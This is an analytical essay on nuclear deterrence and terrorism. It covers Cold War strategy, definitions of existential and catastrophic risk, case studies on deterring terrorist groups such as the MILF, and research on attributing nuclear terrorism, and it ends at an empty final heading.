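# Nuclear War and Terrorism: Comparing the Worst Cases, and What Scale of Harm Means for Security Policy

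## Nuclear deterrence, existential threats and bounded threats

Governments have ranked both nuclear war and terrorism, at different times, as the gravest threat to national security. A nuclear war is a war in which states use nuclear weapons. Only the United States has used them in war, against Japan in August 1945. Terrorism is violence, mostly by non-state groups and often against civilians, that aims to frighten or coerce a wider audience for a political end.

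Nuclear war could do far more harm than terrorism. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND study for the US government, found that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly. The deadliest terrorist attack on record, al-Qaida's attack on the United States on 11 September 2001, killed about 3,000. Some writers argue that security policy should reflect this difference in scale. Another claim, common after 2001, is that deterrence, the strategy the United States relied on against the Soviet Union, is of little use against terrorists. The two claims are often made together, and both depend on what deterrence was meant to do.

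### How nuclear deterrence was meant to work

Deterrence is the attempt to dissuade someone from acting by making the costs or risks of the act outweigh its benefits. This follows Alexander George and Richard Smoke's definition, which appears in *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on strategies of denial. The idea is far older than nuclear weapons. Austin Long's RAND history, *Deterrence—From Cold War to Long War* (2008), traces it back to Thucydides. The atomic bomb made a failure of deterrence more destructive. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that armed forces had until then existed mainly to win wars, but that their main purpose must now be to avert them. He thought the first step was to make sure that the United States could retaliate in kind after any attack.

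Through the 1950s many writers assumed that deterrence was automatic once both sides had bombs. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, by the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter (1958), attacked this assumption. The journalist Richard Rovere had argued that aggression would be folly for the Soviet Union even if it had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after being attacked, and that the ten bombs would probably never arrive. Even if the bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, he put the chance of one surviving at about one in a million.

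Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a force of this kind. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the enemy's attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through its defences and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. Losses at each hurdle compound. For example, a force with an 80 percent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles would destroy only about a third of its targets.

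American governments of the 1960s built their forces around this problem. President John F. Kennedy's 1961 budget message, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) printed in part, called for enough retaliatory forces to survive a first strike, penetrate the aggressor's defences and inflict unacceptable losses. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, gave the size of the American force in the "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967). The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers underground, 656 more on 41 Polaris submarines, and about 600 long-range bombers, roughly 40 percent of them on high alert. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. Delivering 400 of those on the Soviet Union would have destroyed over a third of its population and half of its industry.

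McNamara called the ability to do this after absorbing a surprise attack "assured destruction". The large margin of more than five weapons on alert for every one in that calculation reflected his planning rule that American forces should be able to cope with a "worst plausible case", in which the Soviet attack had already hit American missiles, command posts, industry and cities.

In Long's account, mutual assured destruction had clearly arrived by the 1970s. Stability now depended on each side leaving its own people exposed to attack. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might feel free to strike first, and its rival, fearing this, would build more missiles. McNamara made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at the Glassboro summit in June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. Three months later McNamara announced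 an American missile defence anyway, but he argued against a heavy one because the Soviet Union would add enough offensive weapons to offset it (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).

*In the Shadow of MAD* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2001) recounts that Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, one of the arrangement's critics, put the word "mutual" in front of "assured destruction" in 1969 to get the acronym MAD. In a draft memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, McNamara set a second aim beside assured destruction, "damage limiting", which meant offensive and defensive measures to reduce the harm an enemy could do to the United States and its allies. The two aims conflict, because the better one side limits damage, the less sure the other can be of its own retaliation.

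The United States also knew whom it had to deter. Attribution, or identifying who carried out or supplied an attack, was hardly a problem when only one country could launch an attack large enough to disarm the United States. That country's leaders wanted to keep their cities, industry and army, and its government could order restraint and enforce it.

The threat of nuclear retaliation was most credible when it protected the American homeland. It was much harder to believe that a president would strike Moscow over Berlin once Soviet missiles could hit Washington in return, and Brodie thought such threats had an air of unreality. The economist Thomas Schelling partly answered this problem by arguing that a crisis can slip out of everyone's control, which gives a rival reason to be careful even where a deliberate nuclear response would be irrational. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence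 Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, also describes a "stability-instability paradox", in which each side may feel freer to provoke the other at lower levels of violence if all-out nuclear war is ruled out. Historians still argue over how much of the Cold War's peace was due to deterrence.

### Punishment and denial

The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence, first in a 1959 research paper and then in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm something the opponent values, while deterrence by denial makes the act look unlikely to succeed. Missiles that can destroy an aggressor's cities deter by punishment, and an army strong enough to hold the border deters by denial. Snyder also distinguished deterrence from defence. Deterrence influences an enemy's intentions, whereas defence reduces the enemy's capability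 to do damage if it attacks.

Yamashita describes how Snyder compared deterrence by punishment with deterrence by denial in 1959. A deterrer that threatens punishment is generally unlikely to follow through, but the damage would be very high if it did, and the aggressor finds that damage hard to estimate. A deterrer that relies on denial is likely to follow through, and the damage is lower and easier to estimate. The likelihoods differ because a state may hesitate to use nuclear weapons when its own cities would be next, while an army under attack can be counted on to shoot back. Snyder accepted that the distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a defending army both blocks an invasion and kills invaders, so it denies and punishes at once.

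Long-range missiles shifted deterrence towards punishment because no defence of the period promised to stop them. Long notes that denial therefore looked unpromising for most of the Cold War. This is why "Cold War deterrence" usually means the threat of retaliation. Denial against terrorists involves more ordinary measures. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2006), which defends deterrence as a tool of counterterrorism, describes it as hardening targets and convincing the group that the state will make no concessions.

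### When a threat of punishment works

Trager and Zagorcheva also give the fullest list of what punishment requires:

1. The opponent understands the threat, whether the deterrer has stated it or only implied it.
2. Costs and benefits influence the opponent's decision to a sufficient degree.
3. The deterrer can put at risk something that the opponent values more than what it expects to gain by acting.
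4. The threat is credible, so that the opponent expects the deterrer to carry it out.
5. The promise of restraint is credible as well, so that an opponent who holds back expects the deterrer to leave it alone.

Deterrence by denial requires the opponent to understand the message and weigh likely losses against gains, but it does not require a threat against something the opponent values. Neither denial nor punishment requires a perfectly rational opponent. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed in 1979 that the main lines of deterrence theory hold with much less than full rationality.

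Credibility is harder to establish. Trager and Zagorcheva add that, over the long run, carrying out the threat must not leave the deterrer worse off than doing nothing. Nuclear retaliation does not clearly meet that requirement, since destroying Moscow would not have brought back Washington. Paul Kecskemeti, a RAND analyst, conceded in 1960 that a commitment to fight back contained a "non-rational element". Long still thinks the threat to retaliate for an attack on the United States itself was credible.

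Deterrence requires a promise of restraint as well as a threat, although the promise gets less attention. An opponent who expects to be punished whatever it does has no reason to hold back. There must therefore be an outcome that both sides prefer to the one in which each does its worst. If their interests are exactly opposed, no bargain is possible and deterrence cannot work.

An inequality captures the choice. Deterrence holds when

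**pG − qC < S**

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is the gain from success, q is the chance that punishment follows, C is the severity of that punishment, and S is the value of holding back. Denial lowers p, a threat of punishment raises q or C, and reassurance raises S.

Suppose an opponent is considering an attack that has an even chance of success, worth 100 in arbitrary units, and a one in ten chance of punishment, worth −1,000. The attack's expected value is 50 − 100, or −50. If holding back is worth zero, the opponent holds back. Now suppose it comes to believe that the deterrer is about to strike anyway, which lowers the value of waiting to −60. Attacking is still worth −50, so it is now the better option. For the same reason, as Trager and Zagorcheva point out, extra nuclear weapons do not always strengthen deterrence. They can give their owner a greater incentive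 to strike first, which makes its promise of restraint harder to believe.

Many versions of the formula leave S out. The reference article *Deterrence theory* gives the usual one, in which the cost of punishment times its probability must exceed the benefit of the act times its probability. This is the inequality above with S set to zero. Yamashita reproduces another version, from Alexander George: p(C + R) > (1 − p)B. Here p is the chance of retaliation, C the aggressor's cost, R the damage it expects to suffer and B its benefit. In George's formula, the aggressor benefits only if nobody retaliates. Separate values for success and punishment allow for an attacker that succeeds and is then punished.

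None of these quantities is easy to measure, so the formula is most useful as a list of what a deterrer can try to change and how a threat can fail.

### Existential risk, global catastrophe and bounded threats

Writers on security use "existential" in at least three senses, and much of the quarrel over terrorism comes from sliding between them.

The widest sense of "existential threat" comes from philosophy. Nick Bostrom, whose work started much of the academic research on the subject, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, similarly defines it as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions cover extinction, a collapse from which the survivors could never rebuild, and a permanent worldwide tyranny.

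In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, the US Congress defined existential risk more narrowly, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This excludes a permanent world dictatorship, which Bostrom and Ord would count. The statutory definition is more useful for comparing nuclear war with terrorism because it leaves less room for argument about whether an outcome qualifies. People can still disagree about what counts as extinction. Willis and colleagues note that some research considers humanity extinct once fewer than 5,000 people are left.

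The threshold for a global catastrophe is lower. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough "to significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale, but it gives no number. A paper for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, which Willis and colleagues discuss, sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, which the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 arguably meets. Willis and colleagues also cite a far stricter threshold for a health catastrophe, which is the death of a quarter of the population. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) quotes the passage, including its calculation that this would mean about 2 billion deaths worldwide. The two death tolls differ by a factor of 200, so a claim that something "could be a global catastrophe" means little unless the speaker specifies a threshold.

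The Act also required the Department of Homeland Security to report to Congress within a year, and every ten years after that, with separate estimates of the likelihood and consequences of each major threat over the next 30 years. The RAND assessment, which grew out of that requirement, covers artificial intelligence, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis and colleagues found that the direct effects of nuclear war are well understood and the indirect effects less predictable, and judged that severe ecological damage could result in human extinction. Published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war during the twenty-first century range from negligible to more than 80 percent.

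The Act lists nuclear war, but not terrorism, among its examples of global catastrophic and existential threats. The list does include intentional threats from emerging technologies, which could cover a group that releases an engineered disease. The Act has a separate, lower category, the "catastrophic incident", for disasters that cause extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in an area. A very large terrorist attack could qualify as a catastrophic incident without coming near the scale of a global catastrophic threat.

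The third sense of "existential" describes a threat to a state's survival or its form of government. Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in 1990 was an existential threat to Kuwait but not to humanity. Most politicians who call a threat existential seem to mean something like this, often loosely.

A bounded threat ranks below all of these because its worst plausible harm stops far short of ending a state or a civilisation. It can still be serious. The Federal Emergency Management Agency keeps a national assessment of the worst disasters that could strike the United States, with thresholds for deaths, economic loss and psychological effect, and many events could pass those thresholds while leaving the country and its constitution intact. Someone can always imagine a worse attack, so calling a threat bounded is a judgement about what the attackers could realistically do.

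### "Existential" in American politics after 2001

American officials began to describe terrorism as existential soon after the attacks of 2001. Mueller and Stewart (2015), in *Terrorism poses no existential threat to America*, trace this to the fear of those months, when intelligence agencies expected a second, more devastating wave and estimated that 2,000 to 5,000 trained al-Qaida operatives were in the country. Much of the fear was about terrorists with nuclear weapons. In 2008 Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, called the threat a "significant existential" one. Bruce Riedel, an adviser to the new Obama administration, said in 2009 that al-Qaida posed an existential threat to the country. Senators John McCain and Lindsey Graham later said the same of Islamic State, which had seized parts of Syria and Iraq.

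American leaders were slow to drop this language. Vice President Joe Biden said at Harvard in October 2014 that the United States faced no existential threat to its way of life or its ultimate security. President Barack Obama went further in an early 2015 interview, warning against inflating the importance of terrorist networks by suggesting that they were "an existential threat to the United States or the world order". The security writer Bruce Schneier (2015), in *Obama Says Terrorism Is Not an Existential Threat*, called the point blindingly obvious but noted that it had been risky to make. When John Kerry gave what Schneier considered a common-sense answer about terrorism during the 2004 presidential campaign, President George W. Bush quoted it in an attack advertisement.

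Obama and Schneier both concluded that terrorism is not an existential threat, but in somewhat different senses. Obama denied that terrorists could bring down the United States or the international order. Schneier compared terrorism with threats to all of humanity, such as a comet strike or genetically engineered viruses. A terrorist group might one day try to use such a virus, so terrorism and existential risk are less separate than his conclusion requires.

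Mueller and Stewart had a practical reason to object to the word "existential". They argue that if the public accepts that a threat is existential, officials can avoid asking whether a security measure works or is worth its cost, and appeals to civil liberties carry little weight. That seems right, and it applies to nuclear policy too. Even if a danger is existential, that does not show that a given weapon or programme reduces it.

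### The argument from scale

With these terms in place, the case for treating the two threats differently runs as follows:

1. The two worst cases differ in kind. An all-out nuclear war would be a global catastrophe and might end in human extinction, while terrorism is a bounded threat.
2. Strategists built Cold War deterrence for nuclear war. It presupposes a known opponent with a territory and a population to lose, and so it fits terrorists poorly.
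3. Policy should follow scale. Governments should give the most attention and money, and accept the greatest sacrifices, where the possible harm is greatest.

Governments should therefore put preventing nuclear war well ahead of counterterrorism, and should not expect the same tools to work for both.

The claim about deterrence concerns which tools work, while the claims about scale concern how much a threat matters, so someone could accept either without the other. The Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy said that traditional concepts of deterrence would not work against a terrorist enemy, yet the administration considered terrorism a serious threat. Trager and Zagorcheva think many terrorists can be deterred. Long takes a middle position, ranking non-state groups as the opponents least like the Soviet Union but holding that some lessons carry over.

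Whether terrorism is a bounded threat depends on two cases. An engineered disease would spread beyond the place where someone released it, and an attack that drew nuclear-armed states into war could have the same worst case as any other cause of nuclear war.

The principle that policy should follow scale cannot guide decisions without an estimate of probability. If a war that would kill a billion people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected loss (harm multiplied by probability) is a million deaths a year. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is a thousand. Published estimates vary too widely to show which of these is nearer the truth. McNamara avoided this difficulty by planning for the worst plausible case, and officials who feared a terrorist with a nuclear bomb reasoned in much the same way. Anyone who accepts that method for nuclear war but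 rejects it for terrorism has to explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that one bomb in one city would be a terrible but bounded disaster, provided it did not start a larger war.

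## Whether terrorists and their backers can be deterred

The Bush administration made the best-known case that terrorists cannot be deterred in its *National Security Strategy* of September 2002. It argued that deterrence had worked against the Soviet Union because Soviet leaders avoided risks and mostly wanted to keep what they had. Terrorists, it said, aimed at "wanton destruction", had fighters who sought martyrdom, and were best protected by having no state. It claimed only that a threat of retaliation was less likely to work on hostile governments whose leaders gamble with their people's lives. It concluded that the United States would strike first where necessary.

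The administration conceded that none of the new threats rivalled Soviet destructive power, but it worried that the new enemies were more likely to use whatever weapons they got. It still accepted deterrence by denial. The same chapter recommends preparing to limit the effects of nuclear, biological and chemical attacks, partly because enemies who expect to fail may not try. The "traditional concepts of deterrence" that the administration rejected must therefore have been threats of punishment.

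Scholars also doubted that terrorists could be deterred. The political scientist Richard Betts wrote that deterrence had "limited efficacy" for modern counterterrorism, and that terrorists lack a "return address" for retaliation. Robert Pape, who studies suicide bombing, argued that people willing to die do not fear punishment. Trager and Zagorcheva quote both and discuss a third objection, that terrorists are irrational, which they found more often in the popular press than in scholarship. Their article tries to answer all three.

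They also quote a RAND verdict that deterrence is "too limiting and too naive" for a war on terrorism. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had asked RAND for a framework for deterring terrorists, and in particular for an account of what members of al-Qaida hold dear and how the United States could put it at risk. Davis and Jenkins (2002), in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, concluded that deterrence covered too little and recommended a wider strategy of "influence", which they drew as a ladder with ten rungs. The four gentlest are to co-opt, induce, persuade and dissuade. The other six are all forms of deterrence, ranging from threats, added risk and better defences to punishing, defeating or crushing one group as a lesson for the future.

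Davis and Jenkins thought it useless to ask whether al-Qaida as a whole could be deterred. They asked instead which people in its network a given measure might influence, and in what circumstances. Osama bin Laden's commitment seemed unshakable to them, but a wealthy financier's did not. Trager and Zagorcheva made a similar argument, and the two pairs differed mainly over how often the United States could bargain with terrorist groups. Davis and Jenkins doubted that it could credibly promise restraint to organisations it was openly trying to destroy. Trager and Zagorcheva agreed about the core of al-Qaida but thought that most other groups were different.

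### Whether terrorists are irrational

Deterrence can work on an opponent who is only partly rational, and Trager and Zagorcheva argue that most terrorist groups are rational enough, even if some members are not. Groups rank their goals and choose methods that serve them. Betts himself described terrorism as a strategic choice by weak actors with no other means. Suicide attacks rose from 41 in the 1980s to 100 in the 1990s and 174 in 2000–03. Pape argued that they increased because groups had seen them work against democracies.

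A rational group can still misjudge its opponent. The United States withdrew from Beirut after the bombings of 1983 and from Somalia after losing eighteen soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993. Between 1983 and 1998 it suffered about 2,400 terrorist incidents and retaliated militarily for three of them. Trager and Zagorcheva think bin Laden may have inferred that it would not fight. If so, he weighed the risks as deterrence assumes but misjudged how the United States would respond. Davis and Jenkins similarly regard the attacks of September 2001 as a failure of deterrence, although they note that others disagree.

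He may also have wanted the United States to retaliate. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, published in *Homeland Security Affairs*, points out that terrorists often try to provoke a response. When a heavy-handed state kills bystanders, the group it is fighting may gain recruits and money. A group that seeks retaliation for this reason is rational, and threatening it with retaliation makes matters worse. This seems a more serious problem for deterrence than irrationality.

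### Groups that value their cause above life

Trager and Zagorcheva call motivation the most serious difficulty in deterring terrorists. They sort terrorist groups by how much the groups value political aims over life, liberty and property, and by whether the deterring state could tolerate any of those aims.

Ordinary threats of prison or death may deter less committed terrorists. Against a highly committed group, the state can threaten the cause instead, and stronger commitment to the cause gives the state more leverage. This works only if the group has something to gain from the state's restraint, but many groups do. In 2005 the US State Department listed 42 foreign terrorist organisations, and the vast majority cared mainly about a local conflict. The United States had little stake in many of these conflicts, but it could usually tip the balance by sending the local government money, weapons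 or advisers. A group that would accept the deaths of its own members might still refuse to help al-Qaida if this meant losing its war at home.

Trager and Zagorcheva think that only parts of al-Qaida have aims so opposed to those of the United States that no bargain is possible. They warn that such a group may pause its attacks because it is building up for a larger one, which they call temporary deterrence. A state can benefit from the lull by using it to hunt the group, but the lull is dangerous if the state relaxes.

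A state may also settle for limiting the violence. In April 1996, Israel bombarded southern Lebanon in an operation against the Lebanese movement Hezbollah. About 400,000 people fled, and Israeli fire killed 102 civilians who were sheltering in a United Nations compound. The operation did not stop Hezbollah's rockets, but the United States then brokered an agreement. Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel and its Lebanese allies agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Hezbollah went on fighting Israeli troops in Lebanon. In the winter of 2005–06, Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the agreement had generally held. But in July 2006, Hezbollah fighters raided across the border, and in the war that followed they fired thousands of rockets into northern Israel. The agreement was worth having because it limited the violence for ten years, but it was fragile.

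States usually face several terrorist groups at once and cannot credibly threaten to pursue them all. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that a state announce it will concentrate on whichever group proves most dangerous. Each group then wants to be less violent than the others, and since none can trust the rest to hold back equally, all of them moderate. This assumes that groups care more about avoiding the state's attention than about outdoing one another. Groups that compete for the same recruits and donors may have the opposite incentive.

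### Whether retaliation needs an address

Betts's "return address" objection applies to small groups that hide in a large population, but other groups have been fairly easy to locate. Al-Qaida had bases in Afghanistan until 2001, and the Abu Sayyaf Group, a militant organisation in the southern Philippines, operated from two known islands. States have also found hidden terrorists when they made it a priority. When Palestinian militants hijacked the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* in 1985, the authorities caught the hijackers. According to Trager and Zagorcheva, Italy then released the group's leader because the US government was unwilling to accept the diplomatic consequences of stopping it.

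A state can also hurt a group's cause without finding its members. It can aid the government the group is fighting, support the group's rivals, restrict its fund-raising and press others not to make concessions. Trager and Zagorcheva think deterrence is most useful when force can hurt a group but not destroy it, because a state that could destroy the group would have little reason to bargain, and a state that couldn't hurt it would have nothing to threaten it with.

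Retaliation has to hit the right people. Trager and Zagorcheva accept that tactics which kill many bystanders radicalise moderates, and they offer Israel's response to the attack on its athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics as a more focused approach. By their account, Israel assassinated two of the three surviving attackers without significant collateral damage. But in 1973, as part of the wider campaign, Israeli agents in Norway shot dead a waiter whom they had mistaken for a Palestinian commander.

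### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front

The main test case in Trager and Zagorcheva's article is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which fought for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. They chose it to avoid an old problem in deterrence research: a group that never attacks may never have wanted to, so its restraint is little evidence that deterrence worked. The MILF had already worked with al-Qaida and with Jemaah Islamiah, a Southeast Asian group linked to the 2002 Bali bombing. At bin Laden's request, it had opened its main base, Camp Abubakar, to foreign militants. The MILF evidently saw some benefit in these connections, so the case tests whether outside pressure could make it give them up.

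President Joseph Estrada ordered an all-out offensive against the MILF in March 2000, and the army overran Camp Abubakar that July, but the group kept fighting. After September 2001 the American and Philippine governments threatened to put it on the US list of foreign terrorist organisations, which would have restricted its fund-raising abroad. The American ambassador also warned that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its links to Jemaah Islamiah. Meanwhile the Philippine government kept negotiating with the MILF over autonomy, and the United States had no strong reason to object.

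In November 2002 the MILF promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah operatives. It later provided intelligence and operational support to the army against Abu Sayyaf and a kidnapping gang that had split from the MILF.

The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Peace talks had begun years before September 2001, and Trager and Zagorcheva admit that they can only speculate about how much American pressure advanced them. The ambassador's public warnings came in 2003, after the MILF had made its promise, and the warning about aid implies that the group still had ties to Jemaah Islamiah. The earlier threat to list the group and the presence of American troops fighting Abu Sayyaf nearby may still have influenced the MILF.

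That operation against Abu Sayyaf is their comparison case. About 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers took part between January and July 2002. They killed several hundred militants and pacified one island, and the group then moved to another. Its leaders mostly survived, two of the three hostages died, and a later bombing killed an American soldier. Force was less effective here than bargaining was with the MILF, but the groups were very different. Abu Sayyaf had a few hundred members and seemed to want ransom money above all, so the two governments had much less to offer it.

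The MILF signed a comprehensive peace agreement with the Philippine government in 2014, and in 2019 its chairman became the interim head of a new autonomous region. Some fighters who opposed the talks broke away and later declared loyalty to Islamic State. This outcome fits Trager and Zagorcheva's argument that a state can bargain with a committed group, but it owes at least as much to what the government offered as to what it threatened. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Summary Report of Deterrence and Non State Actors* (2021), which draws on case studies, lists inducements separately from punishment and denial. All three worked together in the MILF case, so it gives little reason to think that threats alone would have produced the same result.

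### Leaders, attackers, financiers and host states

A large attack needs people in several roles, and they do not all have the same things to lose. Terrorist groups must recruit, train, arm and pay their followers. *Global Counterterrorism*, a paper for the Canadian Political Science Association, treats each of these needs as an opportunity for some form of punishment.

**Leaders** are usually the hardest to deter. Those like bin Laden have already taken retaliation against themselves into account. But Davis and Jenkins observe that leaders worry about keeping control of the organisation and about whether it appears to be winning. A state can threaten both by making attacks fail. Leaders with local aims also have a political cause to lose, as the MILF did.

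Suicide attackers fear dying for nothing, even though they do not fear death itself. Davis and Jenkins suggest that a would-be martyr needs to believe that the act is righteous, that the future is intolerable without it, that heaven will reward it, and that his family will benefit or at least not suffer unreasonably. A government can try to weaken any of these beliefs. Respected clerics can dispute the religious claim, and governments can stop payments to bombers' families. Trager and Zagorcheva mention threatening the families but do not pursue the idea, because it could easily rally support for the terrorists.

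**Financiers** are the most promising targets for ordinary punishment. They have money, families and reputations, and many are less fanatical than the people they pay for. In 2002 American investigators traced tens of millions of dollars to al-Qaida, mostly from Saudi sources. Finding such people before an attack is hard, but a large investigation afterwards can often identify them. The main obstacle tends to be persuading a friendly government to act against its own rich citizens. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that deterring other financiers can justify the diplomatic strain, even when punishing one financier would not justify it alone.

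**Host states** have territory, armed forces and a government to lose, so they most resemble Cold War opponents. Trager and Zagorcheva expect retaliation to grow with the size of the attack, so a government may go unpunished for supporting small attacks but should fear supporting a very large one. The United States overthrew the Taliban, who had sheltered al-Qaida in Afghanistan, within months of September 2001. Davis and Jenkins asked in 2002 which state would now want to follow the Taliban's example, and warned that the deterrent effect would fade unless the United States kept renewing it. The Taliban returned to power in 2021, so governments can now see that the punishment, though severe, was not permanent.

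Deterrence depends on the stage of a plot as well as on each person's role in it. The September 2001 plotters spent years arranging money, visas, flight lessons and targets. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that someone who joins a plot at the start cannot know whether it will succeed. People willing to die in an attack that is sure to succeed may not risk prison for one that probably won't. A modest penalty early on can therefore deter as effectively as a severe one at the end, although the early stages are often the hardest to detect.

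### Denial and softer targets

Denial avoids some of these difficulties, because a state can protect a building without knowing who might attack it. Trager and Zagorcheva think denial can work to some degree against every kind of group, including groups that nobody can bargain with. Their examples include fortified embassies, reinforced cockpit doors and tighter border controls.

The drawback is that attackers can go elsewhere. Al-Qaida bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because they were easier targets than better-guarded American buildings in the Middle East. Some analysts took this as proof that defences are futile. Trager and Zagorcheva conclude nearly the opposite, because terrorists would be more strongly motivated if they could hit the targets they most wanted. But the bombings killed more than 200 people, most of them Africans, and a government that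 counts only its own losses will overrate this kind of protection.

Whether a partial defence deters attackers depends on how it fails. Davis and Jenkins distinguish a defence with "open doors" from one that works unreliably. If airport guards search every passenger but never check the cargo, attackers who learn this will use the cargo hold, and the searches may deter nobody. If the guards instead check half of everything at random, they may cover the same share of what goes on board, but attackers now have a reason to stay away because they face the same risk by every route.

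The ability to recover quickly can also deter terrorists, because an attack is worth more to them if they expect it to wreck the economy or shut down air travel for months. Davis and Jenkins thought the United States had sent a mixed message after September 2001, because it recovered quickly but also gave the impression of closing itself down. They compared this with London, which had only modest disruption as it coped with the Irish Republican Army's bombs.

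### A worked example

The inequality from the previous section, pG − qC < S, shows how these methods combine. Here p and q are the chances of success and of punishment, G and C are their respective sizes, and S is the value of holding back. In this invented example, G is 100 and S is zero.

| Who is deciding | p | q | C | pG − qC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 50 − 950 = −900 | Holds back |
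| A terrorist group | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 50 − 20 = 30 | Attacks |
| The same group, facing better defences | 0.1 | 0.2 | 100 | 10 − 20 = −10 | Holds back |

The state and the group want the attack equally and have the same chance of success. Only the state holds back, because it is easier to find and has more to lose. With these figures, any chance of punishment above 5 percent would deter the state. To deter the group by punishment alone, an opponent would have to raise the chance of catching it from 20 percent to more than 50 percent. Better defences could also deter the group by reducing its chance of success to below 20 percent.

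Suppose the group also has a softer target, worth only 40 to it but with an 80 percent chance of success. Attacking that target is worth 32 − 20, or 12, so the group switches to it. Denial has still reduced the group's expected gain from 30 to 12, but it has not prevented an attack. To prevent one, defenders would have to make every target the group cares about unattractive.

An offer raises the value of holding back, without requiring better defences or more arrests. If the group expects 40 from holding back, perhaps through talks on autonomy, it will not carry out an attack it values at 30. This is roughly what happened with the MILF.

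The example also shows why denial alone may not deter an attack. If the group does not mind punishment at all, C is zero, and even a one in ten chance of success is worth 10. The group attacks unless it has a better use for its people and money. In practice it often does, because a failed attempt uses up trained members and may expose the rest. S is then positive, which is probably why fanatical groups still plan carefully.

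### States that might pass on a nuclear weapon

The same reasoning applies to a government that considers giving terrorists a nuclear weapon. The fear is that a hostile state could destroy an enemy's city through a terrorist group and escape retaliation because nobody could prove where the bomb came from. This fear was among the reasons given for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, tested its central assumption that the state would stay anonymous. A leader who did not care about retaliation could launch the weapon himself. Giving it to terrorists, over whom he has less control, makes sense only if it hides his part in the attack.

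No group has ever carried out a nuclear attack, so Lieber and Press studied conventional ones. They used the Global Terrorism Database to measure how often the group responsible for an attack was identified, and how this varied with the number of deaths. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* gives their sample as more than 18,000 attacks worldwide between 1998 and 2008. According to Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, the overall rate was 40 to 45 percent, depending on how Lieber and Press coded doubtful cases. The rate rose from 40 percent for attacks that killed at most four people to 73 percent for those that killed more than 100. For attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major ally, it was 97 percent.

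After identifying the group, investigators would still have to find out who supplied it. Lieber and Press argue that this would be easier than identifying the group. A government that staked its survival on a terrorist group would choose one it had worked with for years and trusted to keep the secret. Few such partnerships exist, and most sponsored groups have only one or two sponsors. In 2013, Pakistan was the only country that both sponsored terrorism and had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

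That list is a little longer now, but investigators would still start with very few suspects. The United States put North Korea back on its own list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2017, and Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, in 2021.

The attribution figures are less reliable than they look. The 97 percent rate comes from 36 of 37 attacks, as Lieber and Press explain in *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), a post about their article. Even if those 37 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 86 percent. They are not a random sample, because many groups want credit for their attacks, and some of the attributions may rest on a group's own claim. A state that supplied a nuclear weapon would pick partners who could keep quiet. In reply to a reader, Press pointed out that the United States had firmly traced the September 2001 attacks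 to al-Qaida well before the group claimed them, which helps his argument but is only one case.

The difference between 73 and 97 percent could decide whether a leader is deterred. Suppose he values the destruction of an enemy at 1,500, again an invented number, with an even chance of success and a punishment of 1,000 if he is caught. His expected gain is 750. If he expects a 73 percent chance of punishment, his expected loss is 730 and he goes ahead. At 97 percent, it is 970 and he holds back. Because the leader acts on his own estimate of that chance, Lieber and Press, in the Belfer Center policy brief *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, ask American officials to stop complaining in public about how hard attribution is.

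If caught, a leader might also hope to escape retaliation by blaming a rogue unit of his own security services. One reader asked whether Iran or Pakistan could do this. Press imagined an adviser proposing the plan to Iran's supreme leader and predicted that the leader would hang him. A government too frightened to use a bomb openly seems unlikely to rely on its enemy's sense of fairness. Leah notes that when officials worried in the 1960s that Chinese agents might smuggle a bomb into the United States, American analysts similarly concluded that China would be too afraid of devastating retaliation.

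### Theft, leakage and uncertain forensics

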